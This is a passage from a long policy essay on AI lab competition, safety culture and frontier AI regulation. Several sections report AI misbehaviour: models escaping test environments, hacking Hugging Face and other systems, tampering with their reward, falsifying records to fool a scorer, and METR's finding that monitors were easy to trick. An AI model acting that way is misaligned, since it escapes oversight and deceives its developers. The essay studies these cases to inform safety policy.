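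A critic raised this problem in response to an essay by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson that questioned whether the West should have just one AGI project. The critic compared each project to a draw from an urn containing aligned and misaligned AIs, so every additional project is another chance to draw a misaligned one. The critic also thought destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so an aligned AI that arrives three months before a misaligned one would not help much.

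One of the essay's authors replied that "one good apple" might save the bunch. A responsible lab could share a solution to alignment, show by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, or develop a safe method that is commercially competitive, leaving the other labs no excuse. The author would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than a single project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

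That preference depends on whether the two aligned systems from the five projects can contain the three misaligned ones. If they can, humanity's chances are much better than the 40% it has with a single project. If they can't, its situation is hopeless.

The critic doubted that companies would hand valuable discoveries to their competitors, and later pointed out that people had kept using models that blatantly lied to them. The author agreed that this was some evidence against relying on customers to demand aligned AI. The author expected a good lab to do more good than a bad one did harm for the next few years, but thought this could easily reverse once AI was superhuman and able to design world-ending weapons. This concedes a lot, because Yudkowsky wrote his standard for AI of about that strength. The author still thought two projects were probably better than one or six.

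### How a race makes the winner careless

In the urn example, each lab's risk is fixed, but competition may change it. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions take time. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows.

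A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the "enmity" between them, so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two such hostile teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win with any level below 0.2, and it prefers a nearly 20% chance of a safe victory to no chance. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3. The runner-up then could not overtake it even by abandoning safety, but the chance of disaster is 70%.

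In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This supports Yudkowsky's demand for a long lead, since a leader that is twice as far ahead can be twice as safe. But halving the enmity has the same effect, so labs that would not mind losing to each other need less of a lead.

Adding teams raises the chance of disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, every team chooses the same level of safety: the maximum capability divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams. With the maximum and the enmity both at 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If every team knows every capability, the chance is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the average lead is only a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Teams take fewer risks when skill matters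 more than speed, as it does when the maximum capability is higher. At a maximum of 5, even five hostile teams that know nothing about one another choose full safety.

Only the winner's AI matters in this model, so additional teams do harm without adding any chances of a safe outcome. Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information concerns only what teams know about capabilities, since every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its own choices are. The finding counts against publishing benchmark scores that let a lab see how closely its rivals are following, but not against publishing accident reports or safety research.

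They also assumed that safety always slows a team down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that it can help a company compete. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, founded it partly to start a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers until other companies have to match them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

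This is one chief executive's account of his own success, but the mechanism is plausible and may have affected OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who leads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios (2026) that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without the August pause. The company had already lost its head of safety systems and several other people who worked on safety or ethics. But recruits can reward a lab only for what they can see from outside, and they can see little of how it monitors its internal tests.

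Amodei also acknowledged that the race to the bottom is "very real" and that his strategy works best for the leading company, whose progress speeds up everyone else. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### The most optimistic lab decides

Several labs can be more dangerous than one even if they all mean well and none is in a hurry. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the reason the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. When each of several parties can take an action alone, the party that most overestimates the action's value is the one that takes it.

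Suppose that training a model would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each lab estimates this value with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. A single lab would go ahead about 16% of the time. With five labs, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. If the five labs voted and followed the majority, the chance that they would go ahead is about 3%.

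So the five labs are much wiser than one if they pool their judgments, but much more dangerous if each acts on its own. Bostrom and his co-authors recommended that each party give weight to what the others have decided. A lab that sees a rival hold back a model should at least ask what the rival knows, but in a race it is more likely to see an opportunity.

### Do labs fail independently?

The arithmetic changes if labs tend to fail together. In the extreme case, all five labs succeed or fail as one:

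| | Independent failures | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| All five labs avoid disaster | 59% | 90% |
| At least one lab avoids disaster | 99.999% | 90% |

When a single lab's failure would be fatal, it is better for labs to fail in the same way than in different ways, because five labs are then no more dangerous than one. But labs that share a blind spot can't correct it in each other, so competition loses the benefit its defenders count on.

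Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each version ran on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and in two cases eight failed at once. Some students had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

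Language models share more than those students did, because their developers use overlapping text and similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, chance would produce about 33%. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), and also found that models acting as judges favor models that resemble them. A lab that uses a rival's model to check its own may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

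These studies measure wrong answers to test questions, which are very different from a loss of control. The incidents of July 2026 are more like one. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face after training that had sometimes rewarded cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic suspects that training tasks that invited cheating were partly responsible. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the two companies gave similar accounts of what had gone wrong.

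Anthropic tested its suspicion by training a model on 80 real training tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, the new model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The result makes a shared cause more credible, since both companies train their models on huge numbers of tasks and struggle to check them all. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

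OpenAI's models escaped from a closed environment, while an outside tester had accidentally left Anthropic's models connected to the internet. But the two labs were careless about the same thing. Both monitored much of their ordinary work and paid less attention to tests of models whose safeguards they had deliberately reduced.

### What rivals have found in each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual protections switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with dangerous requests, including questions about biological weapons, while o3 did at least as well as Claude on most of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one factual test, while OpenAI's models answered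 more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic also found some sycophancy in nearly all the models from both companies.

A rival lab is better qualified than most outsiders to test a company's models, and it has little reason to be lenient. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, OpenAI had no control over whether Anthropic's tests looked for sycophancy, which OpenAI's own tests had missed in April. But the public was already using the models they tested, and neither company could see how the other trained its models or used them internally, or stop the other from releasing one. The cooperation was also fragile, as Anthropic soon withdrew another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service.

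Rivals may help each other more by admitting their own failures. Anthropic reported its three incidents on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and has said the disclosure prompted its investigation. It also used the details OpenAI had published to design some of its simulations. If OpenAI had been the only lab, no second company would have searched its own records. Anthropic might also have taken longer to look if OpenAI had kept the attack quiet.

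In this case one lab's failure protected another, because it happened early and did limited damage. Anthropic still had to search for the fault and repair it itself. A lab where nobody was willing to look would have learned nothing from the same announcement.

### Who can afford to slow down?

Labs find it harder to restrain each other's speed. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Armstrong and colleagues draw the same warning from their model, but Anthropic already knew it had rivals when it made the commitment in 2023.

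By July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among those who signed. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

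Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' position in terms of game theory. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by racing even if all the others slow down, so it would break any agreement if it could do so unnoticed. But if the letter's signatories mean what they wrote, many of them would prefer to slow down as long as the others do too. That problem is easier, because each lab mainly needs proof that its rivals are keeping their word. We can't tell from the letter which problem the labs have, since nobody gave up any lead time by signing it.

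OpenAI's two-week pause in August was more costly, and its rivals did not immediately follow. According to Axios, Anthropic had said days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The day after OpenAI's announcement, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasted the pause with Mark Zuckerberg's view that the real danger is concentrating AI in a few companies. That view is close to what OpenAI's founders had believed. On 27 August, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) criticized Anthropic for not responding to the pause.

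Four days later Anthropic disclosed that it, too, had paused some training. For several weeks it had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models and outside tests of their hacking abilities, and a few training tasks were still on hold. By then Anthropic had no binding promise to keep, and the most obvious reason for the pause was its own incidents. Critics had been unfair about its conduct, but neither they nor OpenAI could have known about the pause, and an unannounced pause can't reassure a rival that it is safe to slow down.

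The two pauses show that labs can hold back despite competition, but both pauses were short and covered only part of each company's work. A lab that is a few months ahead can lose several weeks and stay in front, but the dangerous year in Yudkowsky's scenario would outlast its lead. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a nonprofit, warned that OpenAI might be "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down alone, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

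A lab might still do some good by pausing alone. A participant in *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, an online debate, suggested judging such a pause by whether it makes a coordinated global one more likely. A lab that lost its lead could still pass this test if its example persuaded governments to act. No frontier lab has paused long enough to show whether this would happen.

An agreement between the labs would remove much of the pressure, but competition law is an obstacle. Amodei wrote that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they alleged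 that the companies had agreed to slow AI, and their evidence consisted of such public statements. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. This suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to agree to delay dangerous models could also agree to delay cheap ones.

Officials gave the labs conflicting advice. The lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). At the end of September, President Trump brought the companies' leaders together at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By November, Amodei was proposing legislation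 that would place outside evaluators inside each company and limit the speed of AI that improves itself, which would leave much less for rivals to police.

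## Have regulators made up for weak safety culture in other industries?

Other dangerous industries have decades of experience with both self-policing and outside inspectors. If outside inspectors have kept careless companies in those industries safe, an AI lab may not need to be operationally adequate itself.

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats danger when nobody outside is looking. A group of nuclear experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in their 1986 report on Chernobyl, where Soviet secrecy had kept known faults of the reactor from its operators. Five years later people still disagreed about what it meant, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). In an organization with a safety culture, safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance",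 as an overriding priority. The experts expected every manager to say they already did this, so they added questions that an organization could use to examine itself. They warned that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. They also held that a country's laws lay the basis for safety culture, so they did not treat regulation as an alternative to it.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

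In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated called for strict government standards, but also told the industry to set and police standards of its own. Two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which works alongside the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the official report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes INPO in detail as a possible model for the oil industry.

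The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. About a third of a typical team of 20 were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant and watched its crews handle simulated emergencies. People who run reactors know where to look for problems, and INPO could pay its own experts industry salaries, which a government agency rarely can.

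INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and showed them everyone's results. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 led to a shutdown, but as of 2011 INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units (Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010)). He was responsible for both, so he probably knew more about the reactors partly because he had to answer to his peers for them.

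The owners also had a financial reason to listen. They insure their plants through a mutual company, which charges less for sites with top grades and would probably stop insuring a utility that left INPO. In 2011 the insurer could see the grades only at INPO's office. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, the insurer now receives copies of the evaluation reports.

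The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power to close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. When the owner's answers did not satisfy INPO, it sent more inspectors and letters, and its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Together, the two bodies were able to detect the problems and shut the plant, but at least three years passed between the first reports and the dismissals. Today, if INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

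The US nuclear safety record since 1979 is good. By 2011 emergency shutdowns had become much rarer, and collective radiation accident rates had fallen sixfold since the 1980s. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attributed a drop in unexpected shutdowns to INPO's work. The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence, because roughly 100 reactors running for 47 years without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only a rate higher than about one meltdown every 16 years across all of them. The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO.

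Both the NRC and INPO have missed safety problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The owner later admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

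### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig. The Minerals Management Service was supposed to regulate oil companies' safety, but it also leased them tracts of seabed and collected the revenue. The investigating commission's main recommendation was to create a safety agency completely separate from the leasing business (ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*).

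Separating the two jobs would not have been enough, because the regulator knew too little. The cement that BP's contractor Halliburton prepared for the well had repeatedly failed tests in Halliburton's own laboratory, but the work went ahead. No meaningful federal rules covered testing the cement or the pressure test that shows whether a well is sealed. Many of the existing rules came from the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote technical standards for the industry and was also its main lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator".

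The regulator had the power to act, since the seabed belongs to the public and the government can set the terms for using it. It also had warnings, having recorded 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, about one every two months.

Before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, BP measured its safety by injuries and spills. It reported that these had fallen by about 75% since 1999, but such figures mostly reflect falls and sprains and are a poor guide to the risk of explosions. An explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people in 2005. A few weeks before the blowout, 46% of the crew members surveyed on the rig felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

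The most useful evidence on regulation comes from comparing offshore oil and gas work in the US and Europe. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in US waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. Soon after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain began requiring operators to write safety cases, in which they must work out for themselves how their platforms could fail. The comparison can't isolate the effect of this rule, but it suggests that a company's safety culture depends partly on how it is regulated.

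### The 737 MAX

*Changing Business as Usual*, published in January 2011, praised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for relying on engineers employed by manufacturers such as Boeing to approve technical data on the government's behalf. It called this a good example of sharing experts. The FAA later relied on Boeing employees in much the same way when it certified the 737 MAX.

Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor activated new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

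The FAA, unlike the offshore regulator, had detailed rules and could refuse to certify a plane. But it depended on Boeing's employees to tell it what deserved attention. In 2013 one of the employees who represented the FAA agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. In 2016 a representative asked within Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but nobody told the FAA. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds, but Boeing had no duty to share the test.

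The FAA sometimes failed to act on what it knew. In several cases, FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. In an internal survey, 49% of the FAA employees who responded did not believe the agency would address safety concerns. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

Delegation does not always end this way. Between 1955 and 1991, the number of flights grew ten- to twentyfold while major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to 4 or 5, so flying became roughly 30 to 60 times safer per flight. A regulator can rely on a company's engineers as long as the company listens to them. Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus, and when an engineer raised the right concerns, the company did not act on them adequately.

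### Can good organizations avoid accidents?

Researchers have long disagreed about how much even an excellent safety culture can achieve. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied "high-reliability organizations", their term for groups that run hazardous systems with very few serious accidents. They observed air traffic controllers, a nuclear plant and aircraft carrier crews. On a carrier's deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop all flights if they see a danger. Crews train constantly, several people check each important step, and in an emergency the person who knows most takes charge, whatever their rank.

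The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a gloomier conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying Three Mile Island. In some systems, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and in some of these, one fault also leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Operators then need freedom to improvise when faults surprise them and fixed procedures to follow when there is no time to think, and no organization can fully prepare them for both at once. Perrow thought such systems would sooner or later have a serious accident however well people ran them, and that society should give up the most dangerous, including nuclear power.

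Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both views on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Because no accident had started a nuclear war, he expected to find support for the Berkeley group, but he found a series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm into an order for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway. The military had installed the alarms to make the bases safer. Backup systems can also fail together, for example when a power cut disables two alarms at once, and so can competing labs.

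La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never promised a future without accidents, only described how some groups have so few. Perrow's argument does not show that those groups' habits are useless. But the groups had practiced with technology they knew well and could often see their mistakes at once. A lab that builds the first AGI would have little of this experience. If Perrow is right, some accidents will happen even with good management and good regulation, which people can accept for reactors but not in Yudkowsky's scenario. Perrow's advice to give up some technologies resembles MIRI's call for a halt.

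### Did regulation replace care or produce it?

No regulator in these industries kept a careless company safe for long. INPO, backed by the NRC's legal power, succeeded by making chief executives attend to their reactors. In the Gulf and at Boeing, the regulators had enough power but relied on the companies to decide what was dangerous, so they adopted the companies' bad judgments.

This counts against critics who think that a well-regulated lab can operate safely despite a poor safety culture. It supports a more modest version of their reply, that an otherwise careless lab can become adequate because outsiders insist on it. Yudkowsky's standard would then describe what a regulator should try to bring about.

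Outside pressure also has to continue. In April 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and cited the industry's strong safety culture as one reason for plans to reduce government inspections (Camacho). If inspections helped create that culture, reducing them could slowly weaken it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear utilities had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Many did not compete for customers, and all of them expected to suffer if any one had an accident. Safety also saved them money, since even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Some AI safeguards make a model more useful, but monitoring training more closely mostly uses up a lab's computing power and time. The lab's insurer would also struggle to price the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

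New nuclear companies may be a better guide to how AI labs would behave. INPO membership is voluntary, and by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a government program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. Some thought it was too early to commit. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself (Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026)).

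AI also changes too quickly for a two-year inspection cycle like INPO's. A lab that released models as often as OpenAI did between August 2025 and March 2026 would release about ten between inspections.

The greatest difference is that nuclear engineers largely agree on what a safe reactor is. They know how hot the fuel may get and what happens if cooling stops, so an inspector can compare a plant with a standard that does not depend on the owner's opinion. Nobody can yet write such a standard for an AGI, which would be valuable because it could do things its makers had not thought of. State AI laws mostly require labs to publish their own safety plans and report incidents. A regulator that wanted to require more would have to adopt the labs' own standards, as the offshore regulator adopted the oil industry's, or reward results that are easy to count, as BP did with low injury rates.

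Inspectors could still do useful work without a complete science of AI safety. They could ask whether a lab's staff are afraid to report problems, whether its monitors are switched on, and whether anyone follows up on alarms. OpenAI would have failed the last two checks in June 2026. A lab that passed all three checks could still build a dangerous system, because its staff and the inspectors might share a mistaken idea of what makes an AI safe.

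## What can outsiders see and stop at AI labs today?

No inspector in the United States has a legal right to enter an AI lab and check whether its monitoring systems are running. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable models, but these laws rely mainly on what companies report about themselves.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
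| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The same | Generally more than 10²⁵ |
| What companies disclose | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Technical documents, mostly for regulators |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
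| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Internal use | Regular summaries of the risks | Much the same | Mostly exempt before a model reaches the market |
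| Power to halt | None | None | Can withdraw a model from the EU market |

### What California requires

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) places the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. With each new model, the company must summarize its assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it need not involve any. An earlier draft required yearly outside audits, which the final law dropped. The audits would have started in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

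SB 53 does cover internal use. It requires a large developer to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they warn the attorney general of a specific and substantial danger, so the state can learn of one without the company's consent.

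A company's duty to report incidents covers the theft of model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A spy could therefore copy a lab's best model, one of the failures Yudkowsky feared most, and the state might not learn of it until somebody was hurt.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face incident, and that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blamed the law's training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs and disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier. Labs usually keep these figures secret, so outsiders could not have known which models the law covered. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵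 FLOPs, the same as the EU's.

A lower threshold might not have made the Hugging Face incident reportable. Nobody was injured, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. The incident would then qualify only if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls and so materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models did falsify some records, but apparently to fool an automatic scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts.

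Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Outsiders have to notice many of the violations first. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including assessments of loss-of-control risk (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

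California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). In November he sued the company, blaming the break-in on its lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that it wouldn't show to invited outsiders, but this one came four months after the break-in.

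### New York, Europe and Washington

The RAISE Act covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban. Companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office, described in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office may be the law's most important part because it can write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)), though in December 2026 it could not yet enforce anything.

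The EU's law is the strongest of the three. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a fine of 3% would be about $15 million, fifteen times California's maximum.

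A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed its safety chapter, but Meta refused to sign the code. Companies that sign the chapter send the Commission a report on each model's risks before release. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified.

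But these powers mostly concern models on the European market. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and it is unclear how far it applies to a model that only a company's own staff use. Most of the models that attacked Hugging Face were copies of the unreleased prototype, so the Commission could not have withdrawn them from the market.

Congress has passed no comparable law. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a draft bill to audit the leading labs twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected the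 draft within hours (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

A Senate draft from September would go further by letting the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also override state laws. Neither draft had become law by early December, so no US statute on frontier AI let an official stop a training run or a release.

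### Who tests the models, and what they can learn

Most outside testing depends on the companies' consent. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test models, some before release, but neither can order a company to hold one back. Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive their developers. METR, an American nonprofit, studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own and whether they could cause a catastrophe. Audits of whole companies are newer. Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote such audits and develop standards for them.

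These evaluators' conclusions depend on how much a company lets them see. Someone who can only query a public model can prove that it does something harmful, as Transluce did with o3's invented calculations, but can't show that it never does. The company's filters may hide what the model can do, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Evaluators learn more if the company switches off the filters and lets them read the model's reasoning. They can then estimate what the model could do for someone who stole it and removed its safeguards.

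Evaluators with access to the weights can examine the model's internal activity and train it further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. To find out why the model behaves as it does, they also need the training data and records, which may show that the company rewarded it for cheating. Even if they knew everything about the model, they would still have to read internal documents and talk to staff to learn whether anybody responds to an alarm.

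METR had unusually good access for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published, but they could not edit its conclusions. METR also reviews companies' own risk reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers one of Anthropic's reports, drew on a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this kind of access can judge whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence, but has to trust that the evidence is complete.

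For the May report, METR also placed one of its researchers, David Rein, inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses that a model could exploit. Wiblin (2026) writes in *Landmark new METR report* that Rein found that models had very broad permissions, some cloud jobs ran outside the monitoring, and a model could easily trick the monitors. But the models were so bad at some essential steps that they could not yet do meaningful damage. METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they pursue goals of their own, such as acquiring more computing power.

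Two months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests that lacked the company's usual monitoring. Rein had found unmonitored work at a different company, so he had not specifically warned about OpenAI's tests. But METR had told four leading labs that they could lose control of their models, and it could not make any of them act on the report.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the break-in, OpenAI invited METR back, agreeing on 29 July to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate how its models had behaved. They spent six days at the company over three visits, they explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

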